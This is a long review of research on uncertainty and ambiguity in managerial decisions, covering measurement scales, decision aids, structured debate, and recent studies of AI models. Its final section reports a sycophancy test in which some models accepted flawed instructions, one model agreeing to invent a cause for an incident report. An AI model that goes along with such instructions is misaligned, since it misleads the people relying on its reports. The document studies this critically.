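Organisation theorists had been using questionnaires to measure "perceived environmental uncertainty" since the early 1970s, but managers' scores did not correlate well with objective measures of how volatile their industries were. Milliken (1987) suggested that this was partly because the questionnaires combined three kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose the owner of a roadside pub hears talk of a bypass. If she doesn't know whether the council will build it, she has what Milliken calls state uncertainty, or doubt about how the environment is changing. If she knows it will open in June but not whether she will lose passing drivers or gain walkers who like a quiet road, she has effect uncertainty. If she expects to lose the drivers but doesn't know how she could respond or what the results would be, she has response uncertainty.

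Only state uncertainty should follow an industry's volatility closely, because the other two types depend on the particular firm. The three types also need not rise and fall together. In *A Conversation on Uncertainty in Managerial and Organizational Cognition* (Huff, Milliken and colleagues, 2016), Milliken repeats her point that effect uncertainty may be highest when state uncertainty is lowest. For example, managers who are sure that robots are coming to their industry may worry most about what robots will mean for them.

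Ashill and Jobber (2009), in *Measuring State, Effect, and Response Uncertainty*, developed a separate scale for each of the three types and found some evidence that managers can tell them apart. McKelvie, Haynie and Gustavsson (2011), in *Unpacking the uncertainty construct*, asked people responsible for new products at software firms how willing they would be to launch a product, and analysed more than 2,800 of their judgments. More uncertainty of any type generally made people less willing, but the size of the effect depended on the type.

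People's choices also depended on what they were unsure about. When customer demand was hard to predict, they leaned towards a small launch, perhaps to learn what customers wanted. When the technology was in doubt, they became less willing to try even a small launch. This fits the idea that people collect data when they think it will help. But the researchers told participants what was unpredictable in each case, so the experiment shows that people react differently to different types of uncertainty, and gives weaker evidence on whether they would distinguish the types themselves. The types are easy to confuse, even in written definitions. At one point McKelvie and colleagues gloss effect uncertainty as "the predictability of future states", which is nearer to their definition of state uncertainty.

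### Where state uncertainty becomes ambiguity

Gibbons and Chung (1995), in *Defining Uncertainty*, argue that Milliken's first type of uncertainty includes a second doubt, beyond how likely an event is. A manager has to formulate the event before she can judge its likelihood. In doing so she may be using the wrong model or watching the wrong things, and more scanning of the environment does not solve this problem.

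Their example is the American corn-milling industry, where 1972 estimates of future demand ranged from 2.5 billion to 10 billion pounds. Planners who know that range but can't assign probabilities within it face "structured" uncertainty. They face "unstructured" uncertainty if someone is developing a process that will make the existing way of producing corn syrup obsolete and nobody in the industry has heard of it. Gibbons and Chung say that Milliken left out unstructured uncertainty, and that it can affect all three of her types. Effect uncertainty may be even closer to ambiguity than state uncertainty is, since it concerns, in Milliken's words, what events "mean for us".

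Unstructured uncertainty is also a problem for any questionnaire. A planner who has never heard of the new process will report that she understands her industry well. Surveys can detect ambiguity when people know they have several readings, but they will miss it when the right reading has not occurred to anyone.

### Scales of equivocality

A few researchers have tried to measure equivocality. In *Development and assessment of an instrument to measure equivocal situation*, Arviansyah, Spil and van Hillegersberg (2015) asked 111 people who worked with IT projects, including senior managers, project managers and consultants, to recall the review of a troubled project and rate four statements on a seven-point scale. Paraphrased, the statements were that decision-makers interpreted the project's information differently, that they were confused about what to do next, that there was too little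 objective data, and that they needed to exchange opinions to reach agreement.

The statement about exchanging opinions fitted the others worst. Its loading, which measures how closely a statement follows the scale as a whole, was 0.55, below the usual cut-off of 0.7, so Arviansyah and colleagues dropped it. The other three had loadings of about 0.8 and formed a reasonably consistent scale (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.75). The final scale of equivocality therefore includes a shortage of data, which Daft and Lengel would call uncertainty, and leaves out the need for discussion, which they thought was characteristic of equivocality. People may exchange opinions in every project review, clear or not, which would make the statement a poor guide to either condition.

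Arviansyah and colleagues also measured eight possible causes of equivocality. Equivocality correlated at 0.58 with poor project management, 0.51 with a lack of data and 0.42 with differing frames of reference among the decision-makers. The correlation with a lack of data is partly built in, because that measure rests almost entirely on one statement, that missing data made evaluation difficult, and the equivocality scale contains nearly the same statement. The measure of differing frames depends mostly on whether the decision-makers' skills complemented each other, but people with complementary skills may still read a project differently. The difference between these two correlations is therefore weak evidence that missing facts matter more than differing viewpoints.

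In *Quantifying uncertainty and equivocality in engineering projects*, Chang and Tien scored uncertainty and equivocality separately. Nine managers on a large subway design project answered questions about 58 tasks, and most tasks scored higher for uncertainty than for equivocality. That is plausible for engineers, whose tasks usually come with a specification. But comparing the scores assumes that a point on one scale equals a point on the other, and it is not obvious why it would. The correlation between the two scores would be more useful for judging whether the managers were distinguishing uncertainty from equivocality.

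### Tolerance of ambiguity

Psychologists studying ambiguity have mostly looked at how well different people tolerate it. Budner's 1962 scale of tolerance of ambiguity covers novel situations, complex situations, and insoluble ones, where the cues contradict each other. Only the last kind is clearly ambiguous in the organisational sense, because a person in a novel or complex situation may just need more information.

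Other research measures intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to react badly to uncertain events. In principle, a person could be calm about an unknown exam result and still hate a remark that might be a compliment or an insult. A questionnaire can detect that difference only if it separates the two kinds of situation, and recent work on tolerance of ambiguity does not always do so. *Knowing When to Embrace Ambiguity and When to Fear It* (Wiewiora and O'Connor, 2021) defines an ambiguous situation as one with partial or incomplete information, which this report calls uncertainty. It also lists "managing uncertainty" as one of the three parts of tolerance of ambiguity.

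Wiewiora and O'Connor asked 312 American project managers to describe ambiguous situations from the past week. The most common source was the complexity of the task. Managers said they handled this kind of ambiguity well, but they were less confident when the doubt concerned people, such as what a client expected or whether a supplier would deliver. In a separate set of 18 interviews, every manager said that looking for clarifying information helped. Much of that search involved talking to colleagues and clients, and some managers drew diagrams to work out what was going on. For these managers, "collect data" and "talk it over" were often the same activity, which may also be why the officers' responses were hard to divide.

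In a third study, 275 project managers each received five weekly surveys about different situations. The same person accepted ambiguity more readily in some weeks than in others, especially with a supportive boss, so tolerance depends at least partly on circumstances. Managers also reported better moods, better performance and more progress when they were more accepting. Wiewiora and O'Connor take this as evidence that acceptance helps, but the effect may also run in the other direction, since it is easier to accept an unclear situation when the project is going well. The managers also rated both their acceptance and their outcomes themselves.

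### One industry, different reports

People in the same situation often describe it differently. In the conversation that Huff and colleagues published, Kristian Sund says that chief executives in the same industry reported different levels of uncertainty, and Gerard Hodgkinson recalls that managers in British grocery retailing saw their market in radically different ways despite facing similar conditions. A high score for ambiguity may therefore reflect the market, the manager or both. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Milliken points out that business values confidence highly, so managers have a reason to hide their doubts, and that a hierarchy can produce a false consensus when junior people don't feel able to disagree.

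These reports also do not establish whether people responded well. Lipshitz and Strauss think their officers coped sensibly, and recommend teaching the strategies that experienced decision-makers use. But they did not compare how the decisions turned out. An officer who wrongly guessed that the engine noise meant a retreat would count in the table the same as one who guessed correctly.

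## Designing and testing decision aids

A decision aid is any tool, display, procedure or software meant to help a person or group decide. Researchers can test whether a way of handling doubt helps by giving some people an aid that uses it and comparing their results with those of people without the aid. If ambiguity and uncertainty call for different responses, an aid that suits one should be less useful for the other.

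### Zack's four problems

The management scholar Michael Zack used the distinction to divide work between computers and people. He started from four problems, which Iverson (2010) quotes in *When We Just Don't Know*, a blog post about planning in the US Forest Service. An organisation facing uncertainty has too little information, while one facing complexity has more than it can process. Zack uses "ambiguity" for having no framework to interpret the information, and "equivocality" for having several competing frameworks. Both count as ambiguity as this report uses the term.

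Each problem calls for adding or reducing either information or explanations. A hotel that doesn't know how many guests to expect in August needs more information, while a hotel with 40,000 online reviews needs to condense them into something a manager can read. If guests suddenly start cancelling and nobody knows why, the staff need a possible explanation. If the owner, the chef and the receptionist each have a different explanation, the staff need to rule some out.

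In *The role of decision support systems in an indeterminate world*, Zack (2007) argues that computers suit uncertainty and complexity because those are problems of information. He regards ambiguity and equivocality as problems of knowledge, and thinks methods centred on people may suit them better. He also wants the two approaches tightly integrated so that organisations can learn. At a hotel, for example, it may take a meeting to work out that one travel website has been double-booking rooms. A rule in the booking system can then catch the next case without another meeting.

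Zack advises organisations to resolve ambiguity and equivocality before uncertainty and complexity. Awati and Nikolova (2022), in *From ambiguity to action*, recommend the same order to business schools. One of their examples is estimating when a project will finish. With good records of how long each task takes, a computer can simulate the project many times and report, say, a 90 per cent chance of finishing within three weeks. Their contrasting example is business strategy, where the people involved may disagree about what the problem is. Awati and Nikolova recommend that they first frame it together, using diagrams that show who claims what and why, and only then calculate. They admit that this requires open discussion, which is hard to arrange when some participants have power over others.

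Agarwal and Tanniru (1989) had already worked out a more detailed scheme in *Technological Support for Decision Making in the Presence of Uncertainty and Equivocality*. In one of their examples, a company wants errors in no more than one per cent of its invoices but is missing that target. If nobody knows what affects the error rate, the company faces equivocality, and Agarwal and Tanniru recommend group meetings and expert opinion. If everyone knows that new employees' skill matters but nobody knows how skilled they are, the company faces uncertainty and should collect data.

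Agarwal and Tanniru's lists of tools overlap more than Zack's division would suggest. Both headings include sensitivity analysis, which checks how much an answer changes when an assumption does, and expert systems, which are programs that store specialists' rules and opinions. Agarwal and Tanniru also propose an interface that would judge how uncertain and how equivocal each task is and pick the right tool. They do not explain how it would make that judgment, which Schrader and colleagues thought people were likely to get wrong.

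Zack illustrates his argument with a price-quoting system at a leasing company, and Awati and Nikolova illustrate theirs with a course at an Australian business school. Neither example shows what would have happened with a different approach, so neither is evidence that the division works.

### What an aid could display and ask

The distinction suggests some concrete choices for each kind of unclear signal. Those in the table are inferred from the definitions and examples in earlier sections, not from trials.

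| Signal | Display | Ask | Record | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, like the milk log with no unit | The entries as they arrived, with the conclusion under each way of filling the gap | Who or what could fill the gap? | Which assumption the user made, and why | The missing item, with no default value |
| Contradictory, like two experts whose ranges barely overlap | Each source's answer, before any average | Did the sources measure the same thing in the same way? | Who disagreed and about what, even after the decision | Which source is right, until somebody can explain the disagreement |
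| Unstable, like complaint cards after the voucher offer | The date of any change in how the signal arises | Does the signal still mean what it meant last year? | What each past signal turned out to mean | Whether older cases are still a guide |

If a dairy's temperature reading of 38 has no unit, a program that fills in a default might show "38°F, safe". A program designed for ambiguity would show "safe if Fahrenheit, spoiled if Celsius" and prompt the user for the instrument's unit. The second display is less convenient, but it gives someone a reason to check the instrument.

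Showing disagreement also has drawbacks. In the gallery experiment by Smithson and colleagues, many people who saw every verdict counted only the works that both experts had accepted. A designer who shows every verdict may therefore need to explain how to combine them.

Users would soon stop looking at an aid that presented every possible reading of every signal. A sensible rule is to show a second reading when it would change what the user does.

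### A warning with two readings

Suppose a fruit grower receives a frost warning for tonight. Compared with leaving the fruit on the trees, picking it early gains her £4,000 if the frost comes and loses her £6,000 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of frost, her expected gain from picking, in thousands of pounds, is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6, so she should pick if *p* is above 0.6.

The warning came from one of two weather stations, but it doesn't show which. If the station in her own valley sent it, the probability of frost is 0.82. If it came from the coast, it is 0.532. The red ball from the signal urn gave the same two values earlier.

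| How she treats the warning | Probability of frost | Value of picking (£ thousand) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As from the valley | 0.82 | 2.20 | Pick |
| As from the coast | 0.532 | −0.68 | Leave |
| Equal weight on both | 0.676 | 0.76 | Pick |
| Cautiously, by the worse reading | 0.532 | −0.68 | Leave |

Now suppose she can telephone to ask which station it was. If she gives the two stations equal weight, she expects to hear "valley" half the time, in which case she picks the fruit and gains 2.20 on average. The other half of the time she leaves it and gains nothing. Her expected value is 1.10 with the call and 0.76 without it, so the call is worth up to 0.34, or £340.

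An app that displayed only "68 per cent chance of frost" would hide this, because it would show the same figure for a warning from a single station with a well-known record that implied a probability of 0.676. The grower should pick in both cases if she has to decide at once, but a telephone call would help only when she does not know which station sent the warning. Displaying "53 to 82 per cent" would show her that something is unsettled, but not what to ask. The most useful display would give both figures and the question "Which station sent this?"

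The £340 figure depends on giving the two stations equal weight. If she is 90 per cent sure that the warning came from the valley, the call is worth only about £70, since she will almost certainly pick anyway. The call is worth most, about £520, when she puts that chance at 24 per cent and picking and waiting look equally good. An app that printed "worth £340 to find out" would present a guess about the stations as fact. It could instead tell her that picking is the better choice if she thinks the chance of the valley is above 24 per cent, and let her judge whether it is. The calculation also assumes that somebody will answer before the frost arrives and that there are only two stations.

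### Matching the medium to the message

The grower can settle her doubt with one short question. Daft and Lengel thought that equivocal problems usually need more than that, and their theory of media richness recommends a medium for each kind of message. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Rethinking Media Richness*, list what makes a medium rich: natural language as well as numbers, cues such as tone of voice, messages tailored to the person, and quick feedback. An in-person conversation has all four, and a printed table of figures has almost none. The theory predicts that people will do better on equivocal tasks if they use rich media.

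In *Message Equivocality, Media Selection, and Manager Performance*, Daft, Lengel and Trevino (1987) studied which media middle and senior managers choose. The managers preferred rich media, above all talking face to face, for ambiguous messages, and leaner media for clear ones. High-performing managers followed this pattern more closely than low performers. This is consistent with the theory that matching the medium to the message improves performance, but does not show that it does. Good managers may be more attentive in general, and their superiors may think well of people who communicate in the expected way.

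In *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media*, Dennis and Kinney (1998) tested performance in an experiment. Pairs of people made decisions through typed messages or over video, with faster or slower feedback, on tasks that differed in how equivocal they were. Participants noticed that some media were richer than others, but using a richer medium for the more equivocal task did not improve decision quality, decision time, or satisfaction with the communication. Media with fewer cues did slow people down, but more so on the less equivocal task, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

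This is stronger evidence about performance than the managers' preferences are, but its scope is narrower. It covered only pairs using electronic media, so it isn't direct evidence about a management team in one room.

In *Beyond media richness*, Dennis, Valacich and colleagues propose an alternative, media synchronicity theory. It divides every task into conveying information and converging on what the information means, instead of assigning one medium to the whole task. Conveying often works well in writing, because people can read at their own pace, while converging benefits from a live exchange. If that is right, a designer should ask which parts of a task involve conveying and which involve converging, rather than whether the problem is equivocal enough to need a meeting. The dairy could circulate its temperature log in writing and then hold a five-minute call about the unit.

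### Building disagreement into a meeting

A meeting may still settle on the wrong reading, especially if everyone wants to agree. Two procedures are meant to prevent this by making people argue. In devil's advocacy, some of the group propose a plan and others attack it. In dialectical inquiry, which Daft and Lengel recommended for equivocal problems, the critics must also build a rival plan from opposing assumptions. If half of a hotel's managers want to add rooms because they expect tourism to grow, a devil's advocate would look for flaws in the forecast. Under dialectical inquiry, the other half would assume that tourism will shrink and plan for that.

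Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making*, compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking in a laboratory experiment. Groups that used either procedure produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together, and more accepting of their group's decision.

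In a later study of upwardly mobile middle managers, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, again found better decisions but lower acceptance in the conflict groups. This time the two conflict procedures did equally well. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offer an explanation. Groups that used conflict produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members' average, whereas consensus groups did not. Arguing seems to have helped groups use their members' existing abilities, although doing better than the average member is a modest standard.

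Which procedure is better remains unclear. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, compared them in groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer, and found devil's advocacy worked better than dialectical inquiry or plain expert advice. So each procedure has one study favouring it in some respect, and another study found no difference. Devil's advocacy takes less work because nobody has to prepare a second plan, which may be reason enough to try it first.

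Individuals may benefit too. In a 1990 review cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that people made better judgments after exposure to a devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart also warn that disagreement quickly stops helping as conflict intensifies. Assigning someone to be the critic may keep the argument milder, because colleagues know that the critic is doing a job.

For ambiguous problems, these results are more encouraging than those on media. The groups had to decide what to assume as well as what to do, which is much closer to the bakery's difficulty than betting on an urn. However, no later measurement could confirm the answer to a strategic case, so "better" means only that the recommendations and assumptions looked stronger. The studies also do not compare ambiguous problems with merely uncertain ones, so structured argument might help with both.

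### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have placed considerable trust in the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure that one person can follow alone. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. To use it, an analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. She removes evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart, adds up only the inconsistent ratings, and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it first. She then checks how much the result depends on her assumptions and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

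Adding up only the inconsistent ratings can give odd results. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether troops near a border are there for an exercise or an invasion. Four reports fit an invasion very well and hardly bear on an exercise. A fifth counts strongly against an invasion (a score of −2) and mildly against an exercise (−1). The procedure ranks the exercise first because it does not count how well the other four reports fit an invasion.

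Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half the analysts to use the technique after half a day of training. The others did the same task however they liked.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, along with the share of each tribe that each fact described. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent probability that he belonged to the Conda, 31 per cent for the Dengo, 15 per cent for the Bango and 8 per cent for the Acanda.

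The last column of the table gives phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no measures. Zero means no link, and a positive value means the trained analysts showed the behavior more often.

| What analysts did | Trained | Untrained | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took account of how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 0.48 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 0.60 |
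| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | −0.43 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | −0.42 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 0.03 |

The training changed how analysts worked, partly for the better, but did not noticeably change how often they were right. Both groups did only slightly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Because the groups were small, the training could have had an effect anywhere from lowering accuracy by about 24 percentage points to raising it by 29. In another analysis of the same experiment, reported in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), the trained analysts' probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate.

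Most of the trained analysts did not follow the procedure exactly. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. That was arguably wise, but it means the trial tested the technique as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it. Britain's Defence Intelligence has also altered the technique. Its manual tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

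Dhami and colleagues also report that analysts who applied their scoring rule consistently were more often right (4 of 5, compared with 9 of 29), and they argue for reducing inconsistency. But they used McNemar's test, which here compares the number of analysts who were consistent with the number who were right. Fisher's exact test, which tests whether consistency and accuracy are associated, gives a p-value of about 0.06. A second difference they report (12 of 31, compared with 2 of 9) could easily be due to chance. This trial is therefore weak evidence that consistency improves accuracy, though it may well do so.

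A more basic limit is that the task involved uncertainty but no ambiguity. The analysts had a complete list of hypotheses and an exact figure for every fact, so someone with a spreadsheet could have applied Bayes' rule in a few minutes. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that real problems are less clear, but see no reason why the technique should do better on those if it fails on an easy one. One possible reason is that the technique asks people to list every reading before they weigh any, which might help someone who would otherwise stop at the first. This task supplied the list, so it didn't test that benefit. The little evidence on this isn't encouraging. Dhami and colleagues cite a pair of small studies of 27 junior engineers, in which the technique did not consistently lead people to generate more hypotheses than two other methods did.

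### When the reliability of a source is unknown

Karvetski and Mandel tested the technique on messier evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case contained a background check, which called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants, each with a reliability grade of the kind intelligence agencies use. In one case, a "completely reliable" informant said the suspect was a gang member, while the other, whose reliability "cannot be judged", said he was a street artist.

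Before seeing the cases, every participant turned the verbal terms and grades into probabilities. Karvetski and Mandel could then compare each person's later judgments with what Bayes' rule implied from that person's own figures. For example, someone might think that "likely" means 75 per cent, that the informant of unknown reliability is right 55 per cent of the time and that the reliable one is right 95 per cent of the time. If the background check also points to a street artist, this person should put the chance of a gang member at 84 per cent.

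People who used the technique did no better than the control group on any test of coherence. Both groups changed their minds too little and gave unequal answers to cases with the same structure. The technique's users also tended to rate evidence as favouring one hypothesis even when it barely separated the two. Because the suspects were invented, the study could measure whether people's judgments were coherent but not whether they were correct.

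This trial comes closest to testing an ambiguous signal because it includes a grade for informants whose reliability cannot be judged. But participants had to assign that grade a single probability before they started, so they could then treat it as ordinary noise. Karvetski and Mandel mention earlier research in which 82 intelligence experts gave a "possibly true" claim from such an informant an average probability of 53 per cent. An aid that stores only "53 per cent" cannot distinguish a source known to be nearly worthless from one that nobody has checked. If nobody has checked the source, the best next step may be to do so.

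In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose what to find out from a list of 24 questions. Some students had learned about the analysis of competing hypotheses, and the others had read general information about bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and they gave similar ratings of his guilt. Only about a third of those who had learned the technique said they used its table. The students showed little of the bias that the technique is meant to correct, so it had little room to help.

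Simpler prompts may be more effective. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. This made people less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked. One person can use this form of devil's advocacy alone in a few seconds.

### Two opposite design errors

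A designer can mistake an ambiguous problem for a merely uncertain one and add data and precision that don't resolve it. One of Agarwal and Tanniru's cases is a company that measures productivity by the number of items each employee makes in a week. If one employee's figure falls, the cause might be harder tasks, a change in policy or the way the company evaluates people. Replacing the weekly count with an hourly one, accurate to the minute, would show managers the fall in more detail but would not rule out any of those explanations. It might also make managers more confident in whichever explanation they already believed. Rerunning *Columbia*'s damage model with finer inputs would have been the same mistake.

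The opposite error is to open a discussion when a measurement would settle the matter. In another of their cases, a factory's products get worse. Everyone knows how quality depends on the machine settings and the raw materials, but the factory has no record of the settings. Sampling them would probably identify the fault, whereas a workshop on what "quality" means to each department would waste time and might lead every department to blame the supplier. Asking analysts to fill in a table of competing hypotheses about the four tribes was a mild version of this error, since they only needed to multiply the numbers, and the procedure distracted them from some of those numbers.

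Before choosing between more data and more discussion, a group could have each member separately write down what they would conclude from each possible result. If the answers agree, the group can go ahead and collect the data. If they differ, the members should talk first, because otherwise they will have the same argument after collecting the data. The bakery staff would have found out in ten minutes that "too dear" meant different things to each of them. But the exercise cannot reveal a reading that nobody in the room has thought of. If the staff had all agreed that a recovery in March would prove that the bread had been too expensive, they would have gone ahead and collected the data, and still known nothing about the buses.

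## Studies of AI decision aids under ambiguity

Zack assigned information problems to computers and ambiguity to people, which made sense when decision software needed structured inputs. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take a vague, plain-language brief and return a recommendation. It could help with an ambiguous problem by pointing out a second reading, or make the problem worse by picking one reading without mentioning the others.

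### Thirty problems with planted ambiguities

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote ten strategic, ten tactical and ten operational management problems and planted three ambiguities in each. In one, a company has built an AI companion called Kai, and some test users have become emotionally dependent on it. The managers can expand aggressively, launch with limits and warnings, or require medical oversight. The company's constitution bans features that create dependency, but a new investor wants as many users as possible to return every day. The launch also depends on the outcome of an "AI Safety Summit", and Kai must achieve "broad market adoption", which nobody has defined.

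The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat definitions and examples of four types of ambiguity. For each problem, the models had to name the three types present and write a question to resolve each one. All four developers have since released newer models. The table shows how many planted ambiguities each model found, calculated from the paper's detection rates.

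| Type and example | Planted | Gemini | Claude | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual uncertainty: the unknown outcome of the summit | 23 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Definition imprecision: "broad market adoption" | 23 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Knowledge inconsistency: the constitution against the investor | 22 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Linguistic imprecision: "all new and underperforming channels" | 22 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 12 |
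| Total | 90 | 86 | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| Share found | | 0.956 | 0.922 | 0.878 | 0.833 |

The models almost always found contradictions and vague goals. They did worst on unclear wording, such as "new and underperforming channels," which could mean channels that are both or channels that are either.

The overall scores are less impressive than they look, because each problem contained three of the four types and the models had to name exactly three. Any answer would get at least two right, and guessing would score 0.75 on average. On the stricter measure of naming all three correctly, Gemini succeeded on 26 of the 30 problems, Claude on 23, GPT on 19 and DeepSeek on 15, while guessing would succeed on seven or eight. All four models beat chance, but the published scores obscure by how much. DeepSeek did worse than chance at identifying unclear wording, finding it in 12 of the 22 problems that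 had it and reporting it in seven of the eight that did not.

Telling the models to find three ambiguities stopped them from listing everything as a precaution. But it also meant the test could not show whether a model would notice an ambiguity without being prompted to look for one, or recognise that a clear problem had none.

### What the experts' answers changed

Three management academics then answered Gemini's questions, taking ten problems each. Ozturk Birim and colleagues used the answers to write two more versions of every problem, one with a single ambiguity left and one with none. Gemini recommended an action for each of the 90 versions, in a new session each time. Claude scored the recommendations from 1 to 5 on how well they met the stated constraints, whether an experienced executive would agree, how well Gemini justified them, and how easily a manager could act on them.

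The average score for meeting constraints rose from 3.15 with three ambiguities to 4.53 with none. Scores for agreement and justification also rose significantly. Scores for how easily a manager could act on the advice barely depended on ambiguity, perhaps partly because they were already high. A manager therefore cannot infer from a practical plan that the brief was clear.

In the Kai problem, the experts all but made the decision when they resolved the ambiguities, before Gemini saw the clarified version. In that version, users' long-term health takes priority over daily retention, and the summit will restrict addictive designs. Both details count against aggressive expansion. The summit will still allow non-medical products, and adoption means use as a "daily lifestyle companion", which count against medical oversight. Gemini recommended limits and warnings for both the ambiguous and clarified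 versions, but none of the four scores measures whether clarification changed the choice.

Some of the experts' answers resolved ambiguity, while others removed uncertainty. Ranking health above retention resolves an ambiguity, because a company can set its own priorities. But no manager can settle the outcome of a future summit by answering a question. When the experts stipulated that outcome, they removed uncertainty by supplying a fact that a real company would lack.

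Part of the improvement in meeting constraints may come from how the researchers rewrote the problems. In the original Kai problem, no plan could fully satisfy both the constitution and the investor. The clarified version drops the investor's demand and adds explicit instructions that are easy to follow. Scoring all three recommendations against the clarified version would be more informative, because it would show how often Gemini misinterpreted the managers' wishes when given the ambiguous version.

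The gain also depends on Claude's scoring. When 16 practising managers rated ten scenarios, their average ratings ranked the answers in much the same order as Claude's (a correlation of 0.72). But for meeting constraints, the managers gave an average of 4.66 and Claude gave 3.20, so the managers might have seen much less room for improvement. The managers also hardly agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.16 between two managers.

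### Instructions that should have been questioned

A manager's answer to a clarifying question can be wrong. Ozturk Birim and colleagues added a flawed instruction to each of three clarified problems to test for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whatever the user seems to believe.

One instruction defined broad adoption of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Another told the company to move half its bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level. The third told the model to invent a cause for an incident so that a report would be ready in seven days. Claude challenged all three. Gemini accepted the target of 100 users and challenged the other two instructions. GPT also accepted the target, tried to redefine the bottle goal to make it workable, and refused to invent a cause. DeepSeek accepted all three instructions.

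The paper tested only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so its results are closer to anecdotes than to measurements. Contrary to the paper's claim, the bottle instruction is technically possible to follow, because the company could replace the customers it moves with new ones. GPT's search for a workable reading was fairly sensible, though asking the manager would have been better.

### Whether models ask before they answer

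Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested what models do when nobody tells them to look for ambiguity. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. When asked the question itself, the models in most cases answered more than 95 per cent of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions.

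This gap probably overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity. Most of them labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their success came from using the label freely. The question-answering prompt also asked for a direct answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The models were fairly old, and included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Newer models ask more often when they have an easy way to do so, but how often they ask varies widely between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested models on simulated office tasks with some information removed and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash in none of 100. The first question typically came 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the work, when a model may already have done much of it based on the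 wrong reading.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask questions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose a training method with two rewards. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer, so a question, like the fruit grower's telephone call, is valued only for what its answer adds. The model earns the second by asking when a query is ambiguous and answering when it is clear. The first reward needs training examples labelled with a correct answer, and the second needs examples labelled as ambiguous or clear. The Kai problem has no agreed correct answer, so the first reward can't be applied to it.

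### Searching when a question would help

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ambiguous instructions with incomplete ones. It tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of just answering. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six unclear ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints either allowed several readings or lacked something essential. The researchers ran the models with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

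A run counted as a success if the agent finished the intended task without breaking its rules. Agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs with complete instructions. Nobody replied to their questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed. Huang and colleagues therefore also estimated how often agents would have succeeded if they had received the complete instructions whenever they asked a question.

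| Unclear part | Form | Success | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Several readings | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal | Missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | Several readings | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context | Missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | Several readings | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints | Missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

In the initial estimate, missing information did more harm than ambiguous information. Once the estimate accounted for questions, ambiguous goals did more harm than missing ones. Agents may notice a missing goal and ask about it, but proceed without asking when a vague goal gives them something plausible to do. People could also proceed without asking when their first reading is plausible.

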